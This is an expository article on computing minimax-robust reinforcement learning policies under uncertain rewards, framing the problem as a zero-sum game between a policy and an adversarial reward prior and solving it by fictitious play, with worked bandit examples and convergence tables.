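# Computing robust policies by fictitious play between a policy and an adversarial reward prior

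## What game do a policy and an adversarial reward prior play?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A person has to specify that reward first, and is often unsure what it should be. One way to handle this uncertainty is to list several candidate reward functions and look for the behaviour that does best when each behaviour is judged by its worst result under any candidate. A computer can solve this problem as a game in which an imaginary opponent chooses the reward function to make the learner do badly. The robust behaviour is the learner's best play against that opponent. Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949, finds this best play approximately by having each side repeatedly respond to the average of the other's past choices.

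The right reward for a self-driving car is uncertain because passengers weigh speed, safety and comfort differently, even though roads, brakes and traffic behave the same for all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions* (Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues, 2019) motivates the problem with this example. Personalised driving systems usually represent a passenger's preferences as a set of weights. The reward in *Drive My Way* (2026) is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort terms. The reward in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) has one entry for basic driving competence, which no passenger can change, and four for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency.

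The weights can fall mostly on one feature. In the simulations of *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026), one passenger's mood depended only on speed, and the controller that learned from her put a weight between 0.865 and 0.983 on speed, leaving little for acceleration and motion sickness. People agree more on some features than others. In a user study in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), preferences varied widely on keeping to the middle of the lane but hardly at all on speed or avoiding collisions, so a sensible list of candidate rewards would differ mostly on lane-keeping.

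These systems either learn the passenger's weights or take them as an instruction. The game addresses a different problem, in which the car must settle on a way of driving without knowing the weights.

### The task and two targets for it

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states) and dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state doesn't depend on anything earlier. The process also has a reward function r(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

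An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Many authors discount rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. Discounting makes less difference than it seems to. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, note that a discounted task is the same as an undiscounted one that ends with probability 1 − γ at every step. J(π, r) denotes the expected return of policy π under reward function r.

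Now let the designer be unsure about r and about nothing else. The reward set is a finite list of candidates r1, ..., rk, all defined on the same states, actions and dynamics. A reward prior q is a probability distribution over that list: q1 is the probability of r1, q2 that of r2, and so on. The expected return of a policy under a prior is then

U(π, q) = q1 J(π, r1) + q2 J(π, r2) + ... + qk J(π, rk).

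A designer who trusts some particular prior will want the policy that maximises U(π, q) for that q. This is the Bayes-optimal policy, and finding it takes no new machinery. An expected return is an expected sum of rewards, and expectations of sums split up, so the weights q1, ..., qk can move inside:

U(π, q) = J(π, rq), where rq(s, a) = q1 r1(s, a) + ... + qk rk(s, a).

The right-hand side is the expected return in an ordinary task whose reward is the average of the candidates. Eysenbach and colleagues observe that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore find the Bayes-optimal policy by training on rq. If the candidates are weighted sums of the same few features, their average is the reward of a passenger with the average weights, and the car drives for that passenger even if no such person exists.

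A designer who trusts no prior might instead want a floor. The minimax policy is the one whose worst-case expected return is as high as possible:

maximise over π the smallest of J(π, r1), ..., J(π, rk).

Statisticians coined the term "minimax" for losses, where the aim is to minimise the maximum. With rewards, the aim is to maximise the minimum, so some papers write "maximin" instead.

Eysenbach and colleagues use a bandit to show how far apart the two targets can be. A bandit is a task with one state and one step, where the only decision is which arm to pull. This one has 21 arms, numbered 0 to 20. The goal is an unknown arm, either 0 or one of 11 to 20, and the reward is minus the squared distance between the arm pulled and the goal. Under a uniform prior over the eleven possible goals, the average goal is about 14.1, so the Bayes-optimal arm is 14. Its average return is about −27, but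 its return is −196 if the goal is arm 0. The minimax arm is 10, halfway between the extremes, with an average return of about −44 and a worst-case return of −100. (The paper prints 16 for the Bayes-optimal arm and 11 for the minimax arm, but its own formula gives 14 and 10.) Choosing arm 10 over arm 14 therefore raises the worst-case return by 96 and lowers the average by about 17. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the designer believes in the uniform prior.

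### Why the expected return is linear on both sides

Finding the Bayes-optimal policy reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning on the average of the candidate rewards. Finding the minimax policy doesn't, because the minimum over candidates is taken outside the expectation, which leaves no single averaged reward to train on. It instead reduces to solving a game, which is well-behaved because the expected return is linear in each player's choice when that choice is described in the right way.

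U(π, q) is linear in the prior because, for a fixed policy, it is a weighted average of k fixed numbers. Linearity on the policy's side takes more care, since the expected return is not linear in the action probabilities. For example, suppose a corridor has two doors in a row. At each door the agent can go on or stop. Stopping ends the episode, and the agent earns 1 for passing both doors and nothing otherwise. "Always go on" returns 1 and "always stop" returns 0. An agent that tosses a coin before the episode and then follows one of these two policies throughout returns 1/2 on average. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities instead gives an agent that goes on with probability 1/2 at each door, which returns only 1/4 on average.

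The description that makes the return linear is the occupancy measure. For a policy π it records, for every state-action pair, the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted where returns are:

dπ(s, a) = the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, ... of γ^t × (probability that π is in s and takes a at step t).

Multiplying each entry by the reward for that pair and adding up gives the expected return:

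J(π, r) = the sum over all (s, a) of dπ(s, a) r(s, a).

This step only changes the order of summation. J adds up rewards step by step, while the occupancy form first totals the visits to each state-action pair and then multiplies that total by the pair's reward. This is useful because the dynamics no longer appear in the objective. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends the occupancy measure for this reason, since it removes the recursive structure of the return.

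The dynamics constrain which occupancy measures are possible. The expected number of visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the expected number of transitions into it. These equations and the requirement that no entry be negative are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) notes that this set is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and compact (closed and bounded), the two properties that matter for optimisation.

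It is also easy to convert an occupancy measure back into a policy. In each state s, the policy takes action a with probability π(a | s) equal to d(s, a) divided by the sum of d(s, ·) over all actions. In states that the agent never reaches, any action will do. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates the theorem, from Puterman's textbook, that this policy has exactly the original occupancy measure.

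In the corridor, the coin-tossing agent reaches the first door in every episode and goes on half the time. It reaches the second door in half the episodes and always goes on, because it only gets there when the coin toss gave "always go on". Dividing how often it goes on at each door by how often it reaches that door gives a policy that goes on with probability 1/2 at the first door and probability 1 at the second. This policy returns 1/2, the same as the coin toss. So a mixture that draws one policy at the start of an episode and sticks to it has an equivalent single policy, but we get it by averaging occupancy measures. This conversion is often impractical with large neural networks, where it is easier to keep the mixture itself.

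### The game

Put the two halves together and the expected return is

U(π, q) = the sum over (s, a) and over i of dπ(s, a) × ri(s, a) × qi,

which is linear in the occupancy measure when the prior stays fixed, and linear in the prior when the occupancy measure stays fixed. One player, the policy player, picks π and wants U to be high. The other, the prior player, picks q and wants it to be low. What one gains the other loses, so this is a two-player zero-sum game.

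McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, set up this game with costs in place of rewards. In their example, a robot has to cross a mapped building where an opponent has hidden sensors. Each sensor placement defines a different cost for each location. The robot cannot detect the sensors, and its goal is to minimise its expected time in view under the worst distribution over placements. In 2019, Eysenbach and colleagues reformulated the game with a reward prior, in which the opponent's distribution represents the designer's uncertainty and no actual opponent is needed.

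In game theory, a pure strategy is a single choice and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The policy player's pure strategies are the deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state. Their number is finite but grows very quickly. With ten states and four actions there are 4^10, just over a million. The prior player's pure strategies are the k reward functions, and a reward prior is a mixed strategy. McMahan and colleagues use the occupancy measure (which they call the visitation frequencies) to show that every mixture of deterministic policies is equivalent to a stochastic policy, and vice versa. The game is therefore a finite table of numbers, usually too large to write out, with one row for each deterministic policy and one column for each reward function.

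Against an adversary, the policy player may need to randomize, because a deterministic policy can be easy to exploit. Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always shows rock loses to anyone who has noticed. When the reward is known, randomizing is unnecessary because some deterministic policy always does as well as any other policy. In McMahan and colleagues' robot problem, the opponent places one sensor in any of four locations, facing any of eight directions. At the solution, the robot picks its path at random from several, and the opponent puts nearly all its probability on four placements, with weights 0.18, 0.42, 0.11 and 0.28.

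A player's best response is its best choice when the other player's choice is fixed. The policy player's best response to a prior is the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior. The prior player's best response to a policy is to put all the probability on the reward function that gives the policy the lowest expected return. U is a weighted average of the policy's expected returns under the k reward functions, so no prior can make U lower than the smallest of them. A policy's expected return under its worst prior is therefore the same as under its worst reward function, which is why the game over priors solves the original problem, even though that problem had no priors.

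Does it matter who moves first? Let W(π) be the worst-case expected return of π over the reward set, and let V(q) be the best expected return that any policy can reach under q. If the policy player has to commit first and the prior player sees the policy, the best the policy player can secure is the maximum of W. If the prior player commits first, the policy player gets to respond, and the best the prior player can do is to hold the return down to the minimum of V. Moving second cannot hurt. For any policy and any prior,

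W(π) ≤ U(π, q) ≤ V(q),

so the maximum of W is at most the minimum of V. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for games with finitely many pure strategies, turns this inequality into an equality:

max over π of W(π) = min over q of V(q).

Both sides equal v, the value of the game. A policy that attains the left side is a minimax policy. A prior that attains the right side is a least favourable prior, under which even the best-informed learner does poorly. Together they form an equilibrium, in which each is a best response to the other.

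With two candidate rewards one can see why the two sides must meet. Draw the probability x of r1 along the horizontal axis and the expected return upwards. Each policy is a straight line, running from its return under r2 at the left edge to its return under r1 at the right edge. The function V is the upper boundary of all these lines, and such a boundary is always convex, as Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, show in a drawing of this kind. Now go to the lowest point of V, at height v. If the point lies inside the interval, then either a level line passes through it, or a falling line and a rising line cross there, and then some mixture of the two policies is level. A level line at height v is a policy that earns v whichever reward holds. If the lowest point lies at an edge, some line through it does not fall as one moves away from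 the edge, and that policy earns at least v everywhere. In each case there is a policy with W(π) = v. (For more than two rewards the argument needs planes in place of lines, but the idea survives.)

The theorem relies on the game being finite. Abraham Wald gave an example of a game with no value, in which two players each name a positive whole number and the larger number wins. Whoever moves second can win by naming a larger number, even if the first player randomises. This problem can't arise with a finite reward set in a finite Markov decision process. It seems more likely with neural network policies, because their parameters vary continuously. Eysenbach and colleagues answer that a computer stores each parameter to finite precision, so there are only finitely many networks. This is true, but it guarantees only an equilibrium in probability distributions over networks, not that any single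 network of the chosen size is a minimax policy.

The inequality W(π) ≤ v ≤ V(q) holds for any policy π and any prior q. We can therefore compute both ends for any candidate pair, and the difference V(q) − W(π) bounds how far either π or q can be from optimal. When π and q are the average policy and average prior from a learning procedure, this difference is the equilibrium gap. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium.

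### Where the least favourable prior comes from

The vocabulary comes from statistics and predates reinforcement learning. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) describes a statician who must choose a procedure without knowing the true distribution of the data, and whose expected loss, or risk, depends on both the procedure and the distribution. He treats this as a zero-sum game against Nature. The true distribution is Nature's pure strategy, a prior over possible distributions is its mixed strategy, and the least favourable prior is its optimal strategy. Wald says he studied minimax and Bayes solutions in a 1939 paper and recognised the connection with games in 1945. The game between policy and prior is the special case in which the unknown is a reward function instead of a distribution and the risk is minus the expected return. It is an easy case because the policy, unlike the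 statistician, gets no data about the truth.

Wald also gives a test for recognising a solution. If a procedure is Bayes-optimal for some prior, and its average risk under that prior equals its worst-case risk, then the procedure is minimax and the prior is least favourable. In terms of returns, π must be a best response to q, and U(π, q) must equal W(π). The second condition can hold only if q puts no probability on any reward function under which π does better than its worst case. Kempthorne (2016) proves the test in a few lines in the lecture notes *Minimax Procedures*, by showing that the two sides of the minimax inequality are equal. Eysenbach and colleagues take their version from the statistician James Berger, and it connects the minimax policy to something that reinforcement learning can compute.

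A prior that is least favourable to a particular policy puts all its weight on that policy's worst reward function. It is usually not the least favourable prior of the game, because the policy player can respond to it. The prior player has to choose a q under which even the best response earns a low return.

Using the minimax principle does not require believing that Nature is hostile. Wald admitted that we "can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did when one has no prior. Berger (1985), in *Minimax Analysis*, objects that the usual axioms of rational behaviour lead to Bayesian analysis and that the minimax principle is inconsistent with them, so its users have to explain when it can be worth using.

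Letting the adversary choose only from a restricted family of priors is a middle course between trusting one prior and trusting none. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* treats this case under the names "robust Bayes" and "Γ-minimax". The solution is the Bayes-optimal policy if the family contains a single prior, and the minimax policy if it contains all of them. The expected return remains linear in the prior, so the game still has a value as long as the family is convex and closed.

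### The two-arm example, solved

The smallest interesting case has two arms and two candidate rewards. Arm A yields 3 under r1 and 0 under r2. Arm B yields 0 under r1 and 1 under r2. The policy pulls A with probability p, and the prior assigns probability x to r1.

| Choice | Return under r1 | Return under r2 | Expected return under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 3 | 0 | 3x |
| Arm B | 0 | 1 | 1 − x |
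| A with probability p | 3p | 1 − p | 3px + (1 − p)(1 − x) |

The policy player maximises its worst-case return. If it pulls A with probability p, that return is the smaller of 3p and 1 − p. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller is largest where they are equal, at p = 1/4. The minimax policy therefore pulls A a quarter of the time and B three quarters of the time, and its expected return is 3/4 under either reward function. Always pulling the same arm guarantees only 0, because each arm returns 0 under one of the reward functions, so the whole guarantee of 3/4 comes from randomising.

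If the prior gives r1 probability x, the best return any policy can achieve is the larger of 3x and 1 − x. The prior player minimises this by choosing x so that 3x = 1 − x, which gives x = 1/4. The least favourable prior therefore gives r1 probability 1/4 and r2 probability 3/4, and no policy can achieve a return above 3/4 against it. The policy player can also guarantee 3/4, so that is the value of the game.

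In the picture with straight lines, arm A rises with slope 3 and arm B falls with slope 1. Mixing one part of A with three parts of B cancels the slopes, so the mixture is level.

Both arms earn 3/4 against the least favourable prior. The policy player is therefore indifferent between them, and arm A, arm B and every mixture of the two are Bayes-optimal for this prior. Only the mixture with p = 1/4 is minimax. It passes Wald's test because its average under the prior and its worst case are both 3/4. Arm A has the same average but fails the test because its worst case is 0. In the 21-arm bandit, the least favourable prior puts probability 1/2 on goal 0 and 1/2 on goal 20. Arm 10 is the only best response to that prior, so it is also the only minimax policy.

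If a policy and a prior are not in equilibrium, there is a gap between the policy's worst-case reward and the most that any policy can earn against the prior. When p = 1/2 and x = 1/2, the policy's worst case is 1/2, under r2, and the best response to the prior is arm A, which earns 3/2. The value of the game therefore lies between 1/2 and 3/2, and the gap is 1.

The minimax policy pulls the arm with the larger reward less often. Let A give reward a under r1 and B give reward b under r2, with all other rewards zero. The policy then pulls A with probability p = b/(a + b), and the value of the game is ab/(a + b). With b = 1, raising a from 3 to 9 lowers the probability of pulling A from 1/4 to 1/10 and raises the value only from 3/4 to 9/10. Fewer pulls of A now give enough return under r1, so the policy player shifts probability to B to increase the return under r2, where the reward is smaller.

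The same formula shows that the units matter. Tripling every number in r1 expresses the same preferences between outcomes, and for a known reward it would leave the optimal policy alone. Here it changes the answer, since the game compares a return under r1 with a return under r2, and the comparison means something only if the designer has put the candidates on a common scale. (Measuring regret, the shortfall from the best return possible under each reward, is another choice with its own consequences.)

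Partial knowledge can remove the need to hedge. If the designer is confident that r1 has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the adversary's best choice is 0.4, and arm A alone earns an expected return of at least 1.2.

### What each side knows, and when

All of this assumes that the adversary commits before the episode begins and that the policy never observes which reward function is in effect.

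The first one is weaker than it sounds, because by the minimax theorem the adversary gains nothing from knowing the policy's probabilities. In the two-arm example, the expected return is still 3/4 even if the adversary knows that the learner pulls A a quarter of the time. But the adversary must not see which arm the learner pulled before choosing the reward. If it did, it would pick r2 after A and r1 after B, and the learner would get 0 every time.

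This also limits the guarantee to a lower bound on the expected return, so the learner may well get nothing on any single pull. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a robot-welding contest with three judges, who care about speed, power consumption and precision respectively, and any of whom can eliminate a robot. They say the minimax policy maximises the lowest of the three scores, which is right if the judges score the policy's average over many runs. If all three judged the same single run, randomising between a fast style and a precise style would help little, since each run would still do poorly with at least one judge.

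As long as the policy observes nothing, its expected return is the same whether the adversary draws one reward function for the whole episode or a fresh one from the same prior at every step, as McMahan and colleagues point out. This follows from linearity, because the expected reward at each step is the average over the prior in both cases. The same solution therefore covers a passenger with fixed but unknown tastes and a passenger whose mood changes from minute to minute.

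McMahan and colleagues call the second assumption, that the policy never sees the reward, their most limiting one. They think it is reasonable when observation is impossible, as with undetectable sensors, or when it comes too late to be useful, as when the robot has already lost the game by the time it spots a sensor. The assumption is a doubtful fit for a car with a passenger, because a car that could respond to the passenger's complaints would do better to drive cautiously for a minute and learn what the passenger wants.

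The two-arm example shows how much the assumption can lower the guaranteed total. Let an episode consist of ten pulls under one fixed reward function. A policy that cannot observe its rewards can guarantee an expected total of 7.5, ten times the value of a single pull. If the policy can observe them, it should pull B first. A reward of 1 means the reward function is r2, and the policy keeps pulling B for a total of 10. A reward of 0 means the reward function is r1, and the policy pulls A nine times for a total of 27. This guarantees a total of 10 without randomising, and no policy can guarantee more because 10 is the maximum total under r2.

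Assuming that the policy can't observe its rewards makes the game tractable. If the policy could learn from them, the task would become a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state (here, which reward function holds) is hidden and the agent has to infer it from what it sees. The best policy would then depend on the whole history of rewards, and McMahan and colleagues note that such problems are known to be hard to solve. They show that without these observations, a computer can find a solution to the game in polynomial time, for instance by linear programming.

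## How does fictitious play solve the game, step by step?

Linear programming needs the dynamics written out as equations, but a designer often has only a simulator and a reinforcement learning algorithm. Together, these can find a good policy for a fixed reward, which in the game means computing the policy player's best response to a fixed prior. The prior player's best response is easier to compute because it only requires comparing k returns. A natural approach is therefore to build a solution from best responses, but whether that works depends on what each player responds to.

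### Responding to the latest choice

The obvious method is iterated best response, which starts with a policy, finds the reward function under which that policy does worst, trains a new policy on that reward function, and repeats. If the policy and reward function stop changing, each is a best response to the other, so they form an equilibrium.

Iterated best response never settles in the two-arm example. If the policy starts with arm A, which gives a reward of 3 under r1 and 0 under r2, the worst reward function is r2. The best response to r2 is arm B, which gives a reward of 1 under r2 and 0 under r1. Arm B's worst reward function is therefore r1, and the best response to r1 is arm A again. The sequence A, r2, B, r1, A repeats forever, and every policy in it has a worst-case return of 0, although the minimax policy guarantees 3/4. Both players mix at the equilibrium, but iterated best response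 only produces single arms and single reward functions.

Averaging the policies over the cycle afterwards doesn't fix the problem. The policy player picks A half the time, so the average policy pulls A with probability 1/2 and has a worst-case return of 1/2, under r2. Running more rounds doesn't help because the proportions stay the same.

Eysenbach and colleagues use a method of this kind as a weak baseline. It cycles in their 21-armed bandit too, and they report that it also cycles when a simulated point has to cross a plane with scattered zones of unknown value.

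A close relative of this method does better in deep reinforcement learning. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) train a simulated robot against an adversary that pushes it. They alternate between improving the robot's policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed policy. On four simulated bodies, the resulting policies earned higher average returns than ordinary training produced, even with no adversary present. So alternation can be useful in practice, at least when each phase stops well short of a full best response. But the procedure does not rule out cycling, and Pinto and colleagues warn that learning becomes unstable when the adversary can apply very large forces.

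Taking small steps is one way to avoid the cycle. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) alternates between computing the exact worst-case reward for the current policy and slightly improving the policy on that reward. In the two-arm example, such steps would lower the probability of A whenever it was above 1/4 and raise it whenever it was below, so the policy would end up hovering around the solution. In general, the paper claims only that the policy approaches a stationary point, where no small change helps much, but which need not be the best policy. Fictitious play still uses full best responses, but changes what they respond to.

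### Responding to the average

Brown (1949), in *Notes on the Solution of Linear Systems Involving Inequalities*, imagines a statistician who knows no game theory and must play the same game repeatedly. In each round, the statistician picks whatever would have done best against the mixture of the opponent's plays so far. Fictitious play is what happens when two such statisticians play each other. For example, if the prior player has chosen r1 in three of ten rounds and r2 in the other seven, the policy player responds to a prior that gives r1 probability 0.3.

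Brown was attracted to the method because each step took little work. A player adds one row or column of the payoff table to a running total and looks for the largest or smallest entry, so the work per step grows only in proportion to the length of the table's sides. He printed a worksheet of 25 steps for a table with four rows and three columns, and passed on an estimate that the Harvard Mark III computer could do 1,000 steps on a 40-by-40 table in under an hour. He had no proof that the method converges, and could say only that if it does, it converges to a solution.

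Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, supplied the proof. Let π̄t be the average policy after t rounds and q̄t the average prior. The theorem says that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the average policy's worst-case return and the best return against the average prior both approach the value of the game as t grows:

W(π̄t) → v and V(q̄t) → v.

The result holds for any opening choices and any way of breaking ties. It also holds whether the players move simultaneously or take turns, each seeing the other's latest move before responding. Robinson remarks that taking turns appears to converge faster in numerical examples. The two-arm example can show why. If the players move simultaneously and open with A and r1, the policy player keeps responding to a record that contains the early r1, so after four rounds it has pulled only A and still guarantees 0. If they take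 turns, the prior player can respond to A with r2 in the first round.

Comparing accounts of the method requires knowing which version each one uses. Ulrich Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (2007) that Brown had the players take turns, both in 1949 and in the 1951 paper with "fictitious play" in its title, while almost all the later literature has them move simultaneously.

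The theorem holds under three conditions. First, the game must be zero-sum. Berger recalls a three-by-three game of Lloyd Shapley's in which the players' interests are not exactly opposed and the averages never converge. Second, the strategy sets must be finite, which is true of deterministic policies in a finite Markov decision process and of a finite reward set. Third, each player must find an exact best response, and reinforcement learning rarely finds one. Danskin loosened the last two conditions. He first extended Robinson's result to continuous games over compact sets, then proved a version that allows inexact maximisation and minimisation in *Fictitious play for continuous games revisited* (1981). This can't cover errors of every size, however. For example, if the learner never discovers arm B, averaging its policies will not add arm B to the mixture.

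The theorem also applies only to the players' average strategies. In the two-arm example, the policy player chooses a single arm in each round, apart from ties, and a single arm guarantees 0. The latest policy is therefore no safer in round 1,000 than in round 1. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) treats convergence of the averages as the weaker of two kinds. In the stronger kind, the strategies that players use in each round also approach equilibrium, and the paper adapts fictitious play to achieve this.

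Averaging tames the cycle because each new choice counts for less. The average after t + 1 rounds is

t/(t + 1) × (the average after t rounds) + 1/(t + 1) × (the new choice),

so in round 100 a single choice can move the average by at most one part in a hundred. The players still chase each other, but over less and less ground. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2023), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, plot this for rock-paper-scissors, where the average strategy circles the equilibrium and slowly spirals in. It overshoots on the way. A player goes on choosing the same strategy after its own average has passed the equilibrium, and switches only when the opponent's average has shifted enough to make another strategy better.

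The play is fictitious because it happens inside the computation. It is a poor strategy against a real opponent, because anyone who knows the rule can predict the next move. The UCLA course notes *Approximating the Solution* illustrate this with a game almost identical to the two-arm example, with √2 in place of 3. In that game, an opponent who knows the other side is using fictitious play can keep that side's payoff at zero in every round after the first.

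### The loop

Algorithm 2 of Eysenbach and colleagues applies Brown's procedure to a policy and a reward prior. Round t has four steps:

1. Average the past priors: q̄t−1 = (q1 + ... + qt−1)/(t − 1).
2. Train a policy πt that is Bayes-optimal under q̄t−1.
3. Average the policies: π̄t = (π1 + ... + πt)/t.
4. Choose qt, the prior under which π̄t has the lowest expected return.

The players take turns, as in Brown's version, because step 4 computes a response to an average that already includes the new policy. The pseudocode starts from an initial prior q0 and an initial policy π0. In round 1 the formula in step 1 has nothing to average, so presumably the first policy responds to q0 and π0 is not used.

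Step 2 is ordinary reinforcement learning. The prior player picks one reward function per round, so q̄t−1 weights each candidate by the fraction of past rounds in which the prior player picked it. The training reward is the weighted average of the candidates. If the prior player has picked r1 three times and r2 seven times in ten rounds, the learner trains on 0.3 r1 + 0.7 r2. In the two-arm example, that reward gives 0.9 for arm A and 0.7 for arm B, so the new policy pulls A. This step takes by far the most compute. Brown could scan a column of his table for the largest entry, but here the column has an entry for every deterministic policy, so the learner needs a full training run instead.

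The average in step 3 is a mixture that draws one past policy per episode, like the coin toss in the corridor. The theorem wouldn't apply to an average of network parameters or action probabilities.

Step 4 looks like a second optimisation problem but needs almost no computation. The prior player simply picks the reward function on which the average policy does worst. (The pseudocode prints "min" where it means the prior that attains the minimum.) The average policy's return under candidate ri is the plain average of the past policies' returns:

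J(π̄t, ri) = (J(π1, ri) + ... + J(πt, ri))/t.

The prior player keeps k running averages, one for each candidate reward function, and updates each with the new policy's return under that function. If the reward functions are known, one batch of episodes is enough for all k updates, because changing the reward doesn't change what happens under a fixed policy. The designer runs πt, records the states and actions, and adds up the rewards under each candidate.

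Eysenbach and colleagues observe that the prior player therefore never needs the old policies' parameters. Their navigation tasks have 18 candidate rewards, so the loop could run for a hundred rounds and carry forward only 18 average returns and 18 counts of how often the prior player chose each candidate. The old networks are needed only to deploy the average policy itself. When the loop ends, the printed algorithm instead trains one more policy on the final average prior and returns that policy.

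### When the reward set is not a short list

A designer may prefer to describe the candidates by conditions. Suppose a passenger's reward is a weighted sum of speed, safety and comfort, with weights that add up to 1 and are each at least 0.2. The possible weights then fill a triangle, which is a simple polytope. At each corner one feature has weight 0.6 and the other two have 0.2. A policy's return is linear in the weights, so its lowest value is always at a corner. If a policy's expected totals are 5 for speed, 2 for safety and 4 for comfort, the worst passenger puts 0.6 on safety, and the return is

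0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.

The game over the whole triangle is therefore the same as the game over its three corners, and Robinson's theorem covers it without change.

Some polytopes have too many corners to list. If each of twenty weights can vary within its own interval, there are 2^20 corners, more than a million. The prior step is still easy because the prior player can choose each weight separately. It sets a weight to the bottom of its interval if the average policy's total for that feature is positive, and to the top if the total is negative. For a polytope described by general linear inequalities, the prior step is a small linear program. In both cases, the prior player uses the average policy's total for each feature instead of its return under each candidate.

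Other convex sets have curved boundaries. Suppose the designer has a best guess r̂ at the reward and believes that the true reward, seen as a long list of numbers with one for each state-action pair, lies within Euclidean distance ρ of it. Writing d for the policy's occupancy measure and ‖d‖ for its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), the worst reward function and the worst-case return are

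r = r̂ − ρ d/‖d‖ and J(π, r̂) − ρ‖d‖.

The prior player lowers the reward most for the state-action pairs that the policy visits most. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) derives formulas of this kind for a family of distance measures, and notes that the adversary is weaker against a policy that spreads its visits evenly. In a one-step task with two arms, always pulling the same arm gives ‖d‖ = 1 and a penalty of ρ, while pulling each arm half the time reduces it to about 0.71ρ.

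A ball has infinitely many boundary points that could be the worst reward, so the theorem for finite payoff tables no longer applies and the designer needs Danskin's extension. The bookkeeping is simpler, though, because the average of past worst-case rewards is itself in the convex set. The next policy therefore trains on a single reward function that summarizes all the prior player's past choices.

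### The two-arm example by hand

In this trace, the policy player starts with arm A. If there is a tie, the policy player picks A and the prior player picks r1, following the rule in Brown's worksheet of choosing the lowest-numbered option.

| Round | New policy | Share of A so far | Average policy's return under r1 | Average policy's return under r2 | Worst-case return | Prior player picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
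| 1 | A | 1 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | r2 |
| 2 | B | 1/2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | r2 |
| 3 | B | 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | r2 |
| 4 | B | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | r1 (tie) |
| 5 | A (tie) | 2/5 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | r2 |
| 6 | B | 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | r2 |
| 7 | B | 2/7 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.71 | r2 |
| 8 | B | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | r1 (tie) |

In the first two rounds, fictitious play goes A, then r2, then B, as iterated best response does. Iterated best response would next pick r1, the worst reward for B alone. In fictitious play, the prior player responds to the equal average of A and B, which earns 1.5 under r1 and 0.5 under r2, so it picks r2 again. The policy player keeps pulling B, and by round 4 the average policy is one part A to three parts B, which is the minimax policy and guarantees 0.75.

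One round later, the guarantee has dropped to 0.60. The policy player must choose an arm every round, and here either choice lowers the guarantee. A second A lowers the return under r2 to 0.60, and a fourth B would have lowered the return under r1 to 0.60. The guarantee can therefore fall from one round to the next in fictitious play, even in a game this small.

Reaching the exact solution was also luck, because 1/4 is a fraction that four rounds can produce. If arm A gave a reward of √2 under r1, the minimax probability of A would be 1/(1 + √2), which is irrational, so no finite number of rounds could reach it exactly. The UCLA notes solve a two-by-two game exactly by the fourth step and warn students not to expect that again. In their more typical three-by-three example, the value is 0.5, and the lower bound on it rises to 0.38 at step 13, falls to 0.29 at step 14, and reaches 0.48 by step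 91.

### When to stop

Eysenbach and colleagues tell the loop to run "while not converged" and give no test for convergence. The equilibrium gap provides one:

gap after round t = V(q̄t) − W(π̄t).

For any policy and any prior, the value of the game, v, lies between the two terms. If the gap between them is 0.1, the average policy's guarantee is within 0.1 of the best possible, and the designer knows this without knowing v.

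Computing both terms takes almost no work beyond the loop itself. The floor, W(π̄t), is the smallest of the k running averages in step 4. The ceiling, V(q̄t), is the next policy's return under the prior it trains on, so it is available half a round later.

In the two-arm example, the ceiling is the larger of 3x and 1 − x, where x is the share of rounds in which the prior player has picked r1. The next table gives the gap for two runs that differ in how the prior player breaks the tie in round 4. The first run is the one traced above.

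| Round | Floor (tie to r1) | Ceiling | Gap | Floor (tie to r2) | Ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
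| 7 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
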